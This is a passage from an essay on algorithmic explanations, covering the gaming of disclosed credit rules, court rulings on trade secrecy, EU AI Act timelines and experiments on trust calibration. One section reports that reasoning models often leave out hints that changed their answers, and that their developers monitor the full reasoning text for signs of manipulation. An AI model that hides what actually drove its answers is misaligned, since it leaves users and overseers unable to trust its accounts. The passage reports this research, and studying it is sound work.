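The applicant would ignore the last option. The bank would approve the applicant after either of the other two, a 10% cut or a 20% cut, but it prefers the 20% cut because it earns 0.10 on the loan instead of 0.02. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this choice by arguing that a larger improvement probably leaves the applicant better off in the long run. That may be true of card debt, but an applicant who needs the money now might reasonably want to hear about the 10% cut.

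They also limit how many different counterfactuals the bank gives out, because otherwise someone could work out the whole policy by posing as many different applicants. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. An extra counterfactual never lowers the bank's profit, and it adds less the more counterfactuals the bank already uses. Because of this, adding the most profitable counterfactual at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. On real lending and credit card data, their algorithms earned the decision maker more than several alternatives, and they suggest that these higher earnings may persuade providers to be more open.

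This conclusion depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that people who change their features become as likely to repay as those who had these features all along. This rules out gaming. If the applicant in the example had a 60% chance of repaying and merely moved the debt to a relative, the bank would expect to gain 0.10 but would lose 0.20.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, compare what a firm and its users gain with and without transparency. They find that a firm benefits from disclosing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, even though users respond strategically. Their model concerns hiring and, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

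Björkegren and colleagues describe one way manipulation can help a provider. In the example with four applicants, suppose only B and D, who deserve the higher limit, could easily make extra calls. At a weight of 1, they would make 10 calls each, while A and C would still make 2. If calls also varied randomly from week to week, this wider gap would make the two groups easier to tell apart. Whether disclosure helps or hurts therefore depends on which applicants can change which behaviors, and how easily, which a provider has to measure.

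### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs in a field experiment on 1,557 adults who owned smartphones, working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They built an app that imitated those of digital lenders, which decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

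The app recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery level. Each week it offered participants a "challenge", and the researchers sent any reward by mobile money. In some weeks the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks participants earned money for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

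The researchers assigned these rates at random so they could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Simple counts were easier to change than complex measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

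The researchers then trained two rules for each trait, each a weighted sum of at most three features. They fitted the ordinary rule with LASSO, a standard method that drops weak predictors, and assumed that people would go on behaving as before. For the robust rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. The ordinary rule for income raised the score for calls made and texts received, and lowered it for texts sent. The robust rule put about a quarter as much weight on texts sent, ignored texts received, and added a small penalty for evening texts.

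In the last weeks of the study, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as high earners or as having some other trait. The researchers randomly chose which rule set the payment and whether the participant could see it. Those who could see it got the formula in plain language, for example 5 shillings for every 10 calls made, minus 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent. They also got a calculator with sliders to try different amounts. The others knew only the trait and the reward.

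The table shows the typical error across all traits, meaning the gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true trait. (It is the square root of the average squared error.)

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use but secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing that instead would raise error by 9.3% over the secret ordinary rule. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 34% and 1% to 17%. Compared with its own secret version, the robust rule's error rose by about 11%. The robust rule's advantage after disclosure was statistically significant across all traits together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495), for which the researchers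 had only 164 weekly observations.

Disclosure also changed what people did. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more, compared with 39% when they could not. Many of these estimates are imprecise. With the rule visible, 17% of the estimated changes were statistically significant in the direction that paid more and 3.5% in the opposite direction. With the rule hidden, the figures were 14% and 21%. People who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong. Those trying to look like high earners appeared to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes could be due to chance.

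The experiment may overstate the loss from disclosure in general. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, explain that they chose traits partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed enough, which they note tends to favour rules unusually sensitive to manipulation. The traits were also fixed, so participants could game the rule but had no way to improve. Some borrowers who learn a lender's rule would become better risks, which would offset part of the loss.

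However, the rules were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. For these two traits, paying everyone the same amount, which nobody could have gamed, would have raised the typical error by less than 2% in weeks without incentives. A lender whose model predicts repayment well has more accuracy to lose.

### From a disclosed rule to a single explanation

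Participants who saw the rule learned all of it, while a rejected loan applicant usually gets an explanation of one decision. How much less the applicant learns depends on the model and the type of explanation. If the rule is a weighted sum, as in the Kenya experiment, one gradient explanation contains all the weights, so the result probably applies to applicants who receive one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a complicated model, a SHAP explanation may not show whether raising a feature would help, so an applicant who used it to game the model might hurt their chances.

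A counterfactual reveals little about the rule but gives the applicant a target that will work. The applicant at (2, 1) who learns that (2, 1.5) would be enough doesn't need to know that the bank multiplies the two numbers. For gaming, the counterfactual could be as useful to this applicant as the full rule. It helps other applicants much less, unless people share their explanations or a broker collects them.

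The incentives also differ, because the Kenyan payments rose gradually with each call, up to a cap, whereas a loan decision usually has a cutoff. Applicants just below the cutoff have a strong reason to game the model, while those far below it may have none. The experiment did not test cutoffs, counterfactuals or attributions, so it can't show how much gaming would result from a duty to explain individual decisions.

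Secrecy may also encourage deception in some settings. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of job interviews, starts from the idea that candidates may be more stressed and more likely to present themselves deceptively when an algorithm judges them than when a person does. Transparency might relieve the stress but give candidates a new reason to say what the algorithm rewards.

### Whether the threat of gaming justifies secrecy

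In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and call blanket claims to the contrary "over-blown". They propose examining how closely an algorithm's features are tied to what the decision should depend on, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

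By these tests, gaming is a real threat in phone-based lending. The number of texts someone sends is only loosely related to their finances and is very easy to change, and changing it misleads the lender. Lenders can much more safely disclose that they look for a long record of on-time loan repayment, because applicants build one mainly by repaying their loans on time.

In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) are more cautious about disclosure. They describe a continuing contest in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and the algorithm's owner corrects for this. In their view, laws that encourage or discourage gaming have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy.

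Experience with public programmes gives some support to this caution. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the rule for deciding who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another study the paper cites, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. A programme can deal with underreporting by checking the answers, without keeping the rule secret.

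Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument against a general rule of secrecy, partly because people can game secret rules too. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day. The same secrecy would have kept honest applicants from learning why the lender refused them. Disclosure has its own fairness problem, because people who find gaming easy gain at the expense of those who don't. The robust rule reduces this advantage by giving less weight to features that are easy to change.

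A provider that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy could reasonably be required to say which features people would change and how much accuracy it would lose. It could estimate this without revealing its rule, as the researchers did in Kenya by paying people to change one behaviour at a time. Using only data from the weeks of those payments, they predicted that disclosing the robust rule would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later observed. For the ordinary rule, they predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. A provider relying on such an estimate for its existing model could therefore greatly overestimate the loss of accuracy.

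## Court cases, regulation and company practice on secrecy

When a provider explains its decisions, applicants may game the model, a competitor may copy it, and a rejected applicant may find evidence for a lawsuit. The law treats these risks differently. As the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit score could qualify, because a rival could use them. It is less clear whether the fact that a model penalises women could qualify, even though the company may have a stronger motive to hide it.

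How much a provider loses depends on what it must disclose. If the bank that multiplies x1 by x2 puts its formula and threshold in the refusal letter, any competitor who sees the letter has the whole model. If the bank says only that an x2 of 1.5 would have been enough for approval, the competitor learns one point on the approval boundary. Many legal disputes about secrecy concern how much a provider must disclose between these two extremes.

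### A secret risk score in an American court

The state of Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Several of the experiments above used records of defendants it had scored. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

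Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, because it prevented him from checking the calculation. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument. The vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

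The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that the resulting scores were wrong. It distinguished his case from earlier ones in which a judge had relied on information the defendant never saw, because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

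Checking the inputs has some value because an error in the record is the easiest mistake to prove. But it doesn't show how much twelve arrests raised the score, or whether the calculation predicts anything. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Under the ruling, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community under supervision. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also required any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to warn that the developer had invoked secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately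 rates minority offenders as high-risk. The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much to rely on a score. That seems optimistic, because a judge who knows that the weights are secret still can't tell how far to discount the result.

The court accepted Northpointe's claim of secrecy without asking what the company would lose by showing its method to the defence in confidence. By contrast, in *United States v. Ellis*, another American court ordered the vendor of DNA-analysis software to disclose its code to the defence.

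### Who owes the explanation

In Europe, most of these disputes arise under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company's fully automated decision significantly affects them. In most such cases, they may also contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. A firm that calculates scores for others could try to avoid these duties by saying that it makes no decisions.

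*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked about it, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which elements it used and how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

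The Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the underlying finding that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

### What the explanation must contain

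In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from saying more than it already had, and lost in 2019. The court found that CK could not understand her score from what she had received, which included a statement that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

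The agency then told her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which noticed that the explanation did not match the decision. The explanation suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment used by the operator had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The judgment does not establish why. There may have been two separate calculations and no intention to deceive. For CK, though, the effect was much like that of the bouncer's lie, because the rule explained to her was not the one used to refuse her.

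An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what she would need in order to check her score:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Someone could then compare CK with similar people, as Le Merrer and Trédan proposed, but the agency would have to disclose other customers' data.

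The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because people cannot effectively contest a decision that they don't understand. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from giving this explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard, because most people could not understand either. The Court also cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

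The Court suggested, as an example, that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and is less burdensome for the provider than disclosing a formula. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation of an invented model, but the agency could still pick the most convenient of several true explanations.

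### Who weighs a claim of secrecy

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to this kind of information whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person should not be left without any information at all.

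This is where the case differs most from Loomis, in which the developer's refusal to disclose settled the matter and the court responded by warning judges about it. The two cases are otherwise hard to compare, because Loomis wanted a new sentence and CK wanted information. Loomis was also sentenced by a human judge, so a right that covers only fully automated decisions might not have helped him even in Europe.

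The European procedure also reduces the risk to providers, because the staff of data protection authorities have a legal duty of professional secrecy. An authority that holds the model can check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not do alone. Cryptographic proofs such as ExpProof could do part of this check without revealing the weights. But the procedure works only if authorities have the time and expertise to use it. In the SCHUFA case, the data protection commissioner of Hesse took almost 20 months to reject OQ's complaint. CK won in 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice sent her case back to the court in Vienna to decide what the agency had to tell her.

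Court records can't show how often companies claim secrecy or how often the claim is justified, because most people who accept a refusal don't appear in them, and someone who litigates for years over a €10 phone contract is not a typical customer. None of these three rulings measured what the provider would have lost. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings from several EU countries in which courts let companies withhold source code and exact parameters but expected them to disclose information such as the categories of data and the main factors. These rulings show how judges have weighed secrecy against disclosure in published cases, but companies may tell customers who never sue something different.

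### EU law at the end of 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the decision is not fully automated. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses.

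It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. It left the general date unchanged but postponed some provisions (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only given itself more time.

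The postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change its wording. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 until then.

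Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A lender that introduces a scoring model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

Borrowers have a more direct right under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the processing's logic, risks, significance and effect on the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the directive doesn't require the decision to be based "solely"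 on automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the model's answers.

Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because other EU law already provides the right. That may go too far, since Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. It could still help a borrower whose type of loan the directive does not cover.

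The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would, among other things, loosen the limits on automated decisions needed for a contract and let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. Negotiations between the two can begin only after that. Until a new law is in place, companies must still follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

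### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants rejected by American lenders to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough under Regulation B, which implements the Act.

The reasons can still be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it counted, for example "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The applicant at (2, 1) might therefore learn only that x2 was a reason. Under the European court's suggestion, the bank would tell the applicant that an x2 of 1.5 would have been enough. The American notice reveals less of the model and gives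 the applicant less to act on. The lender also has some freedom in choosing which factors to list, as the Wells Fargo procedure in the section on disagreement showed.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders in a circular that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular is guidance and the agency can withdraw it, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the Act.

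### Whether a lawful explanation helps the person

Górski argues that technical explanations let companies formally comply with these laws without helping anyone, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed tools such as LIME and SHAP to find faults in models. A consumer who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to a lender's refusal still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to consider age, or what to do next. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead, by giving the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He points out that we expect judges to justify their decisions this way and don't ask for a record of their brain activity.

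The evidence he cites for the complaint comes largely from lawyers. In studies he co-wrote, legal professionals found highlighted passages and similar outputs alien to the way they work. The studies did not test whether rejected borrowers could use such explanations or would do better with a legal justification.

The judgment in CK's case answers part of the criticism, because it already rejects a bare formula, requires plain language and links the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision. A one-sentence counterfactual is a technical explanation in Górski's sense, because an algorithm finds it by querying the model, but most applicants could understand it.

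Replacing explanations with justifications would also allow a bank to mislead applicants, because it could write a persuasive justification for a refusal that the model based on something else. Górski describes a justification as external and persuasive, and contrasts it with an account of how the system reached its result. He suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, and acknowledges that such models sometimes present false information as fact. He is right that an applicant needs to know why a factor is legitimate as well as which factor counted. But the justification has to start from a true statement about what the model did, and only some form of technical explanation or direct testing can supply that.

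### Language models that show only a summary

Developers of language models also withhold information about how their systems reach answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it announced in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that users would see a summary written by the model instead of the full text of these steps. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages but cited competitive advantage as one reason for it. It also wanted to monitor the full text for signs of manipulation, which it thought would work only if the model could write freely. It did not want to show users this unfiltered text. Anthropic displayed the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to condense the longer texts.

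A competitor can gain a lot by training on another model's full reasoning text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the complete reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1's help. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the same base model when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. An outsider might do less well, because DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to it.

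In February 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic was describing its rivals, and outsiders can't check its account without the logs. It said some of the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. If so, withholding the model's original reasoning gives only partial protection, because someone copying the model can ask it for a new explanation and train on that.

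A reasoning model writes its reasoning text first and then uses it in generating the answer, so changing the text can change the answer. This is not true of a post-hoc attribution, which is produced after the answer. The reasoning text is therefore useful evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not a complete record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

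A summary of the reasoning text is even less reliable than the text itself, because it is written afterwards and may leave out the step that mattered. A user who sees only the summary cannot tell whether this has happened.

This would become a legal problem if a bank used such a model to refuse loans. The bank would have to explain to the applicant the procedure actually applied, but it might have only the developer's summary. The German court in the SCHUFA case also worried that the firm dealing with the customer would lack the information, while the firm that had it would deny making the decision. If a European court extended the Dun & Bradstreet reasoning to the developer, the developer could still argue that the full text was a trade secret. But it would have to show the text to an authority or a court, which would decide how much the applicant could see.

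## Controlled experiments on whether explanations calibrate users' trust

People who make decisions with a model's help have to judge in each case whether to follow its advice. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help, because a bad reason might reveal that a prediction is wrong. They can test this idea in experiments where they know the right answers and randomly choose who sees an explanation.

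### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

Stated trust is the trust people report, for instance by rating an AI system from 1 to 5. Reliance is behavior, usually measured as how often people follow the system's advice. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a prediction and how likely it is to be right.

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 70 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, these figures rise to 90% and 80%. Each decision is a yes or a no, so the officer is always right when rejecting wrong advice.

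| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 56 | 63 |
| Right advice, rejected | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 18 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 69 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model in 87 cases instead of 68 but makes five fewer correct decisions. Overreliance, or following wrong advice, doubles.

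If the model were right about 90 applications, the same change in behaviour would raise correct decisions from 78 to 83. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore show a benefit from explanations even if they make people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both stated trust and behaviour in 298 people who used a simulated AI adviser. The correlation between stated trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in one accounted for about 6% of the differences in the other.

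Agreement with a model can also be misleading, because someone who ignores the model and answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly will still agree with about 30% of its wrong answers, if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. To deal with this, researchers often ask people to answer before they see the model's advice, then let them revise. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this two-step design.

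### Confidence scores and attributions

A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether such scores help people decide when to rely on a model. They asked 72 online workers to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions and decided each time whether to keep their own answer or use the model's. Half the workers saw the model's confidence scores.

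Workers who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. Workers who saw no scores relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The scores improved the calibration of workers' trust but did not make the final answers more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so rejecting an uncertain prediction rarely led to a better one.

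In a follow-up, nine people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. They relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, much like a group that got no extra information. Zhang and colleagues had thought the chart might help people spot uncertain predictions, since no feature might stand out in those cases.

In the chart, the bars for and against a high income nearly balance when the prediction is a close call. To notice this, people would have had to add up the bars in their heads, while a confidence score gives the result directly. Nine people are too few to show that attributions have no effect, but those nine chose the model's answer significantly less often than the group with confidence scores.

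Confidence scores can also do harm if they are wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice had a high label and wrong advice a low one, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The 20-point gain probably overstates the benefit of real scores, because the helpful labels separated right advice from wrong perfectly. Even a well-calibrated score of 70% accompanies wrong advice 30% of the time.

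### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

Several early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these experiments were usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone spotted them 87% of the time. Almost anything that makes people follow such a model more often will improve their accuracy.

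Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. The explanations for the reviews highlighted the words that LIME rated most influential. Those for the LSAT questions were short written arguments, which one of the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote from scratch.

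On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Although explanations had no overall effect, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions they tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

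An adaptive version gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model's uncertain predictions less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Greater doubt would have helped only if they had rejected the incorrect predictions.

Replacing LIME's highlighted phrases with better ones chosen by a researcher did not significantly change accuracy on the reviews. But in the adaptive version of the beer task, 70% of the people who saw the researcher's phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. So a company that judged explanations by customer satisfaction might conclude that they worked.

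Every group that got advice also saw the model's confidence, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a confidence score. Explanations might do more for people who don't see one. They also don't always make people more confident. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised participants' confidence in their own decisions, but found no evidence that adding an explanation raised it further.

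### Understanding a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the weights. The weights were an exact description of the model rather than a post-hoc explanation, so any failure to help was not due to a poor approximation.

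In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature model with visible weights were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported more confidence in those predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. But they followed their model no more closely on ordinary apartments, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its prediction far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than participants who had not seen them. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

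The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people. In the third, participants estimated the prices before learning anything about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated the difference between participants who saw the weights and those who didn't. Much of this evidence comes from one invented apartment, so we can't tell from it how often people would miss such mistakes in ordinary use.

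### Misleading explanations and biased models

An explanation can also make people trust a model that they would reject if they knew how it worked. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then wrote three explanations that each matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. Forty-one law students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. In the table, "relevant history" means previous time in jail and missed court dates, which the students had said should count most.

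| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant history | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant history only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is probably one person. The paper's estimate that the misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely is very imprecise. But the difference between the first two rows and the last two is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

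Another six students could explore several explanations of the model interactively, and only one trusted the model. This is consistent with the argument for letting people ask their own questions, though the group was tiny. The students were asked only whether they trusted the model as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed its advice about a particular defendant.

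Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' decisions. They gave the clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to assess three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Each clinician saw nine cases.

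When the clinicians had a standard model with explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. This gain combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

The explanations accurately showed what the biased models relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that the model was using bone density could have ignored its advice about the lungs. The clinicians may not have understood the images, which would call for better displays, or they may have understood them and followed the advice anyway, which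 would call for a change in how people use the advice.

### Whether people can check the answer

One proposal is that explanations reduce overreliance when they make it easier to check the model's answer. Suppose a participant earns 10 cents for a right answer and the model is wrong 30% of the time. If checking always reveals a mistake and leads to the right answer, it gains 3 cents on average. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the effort:

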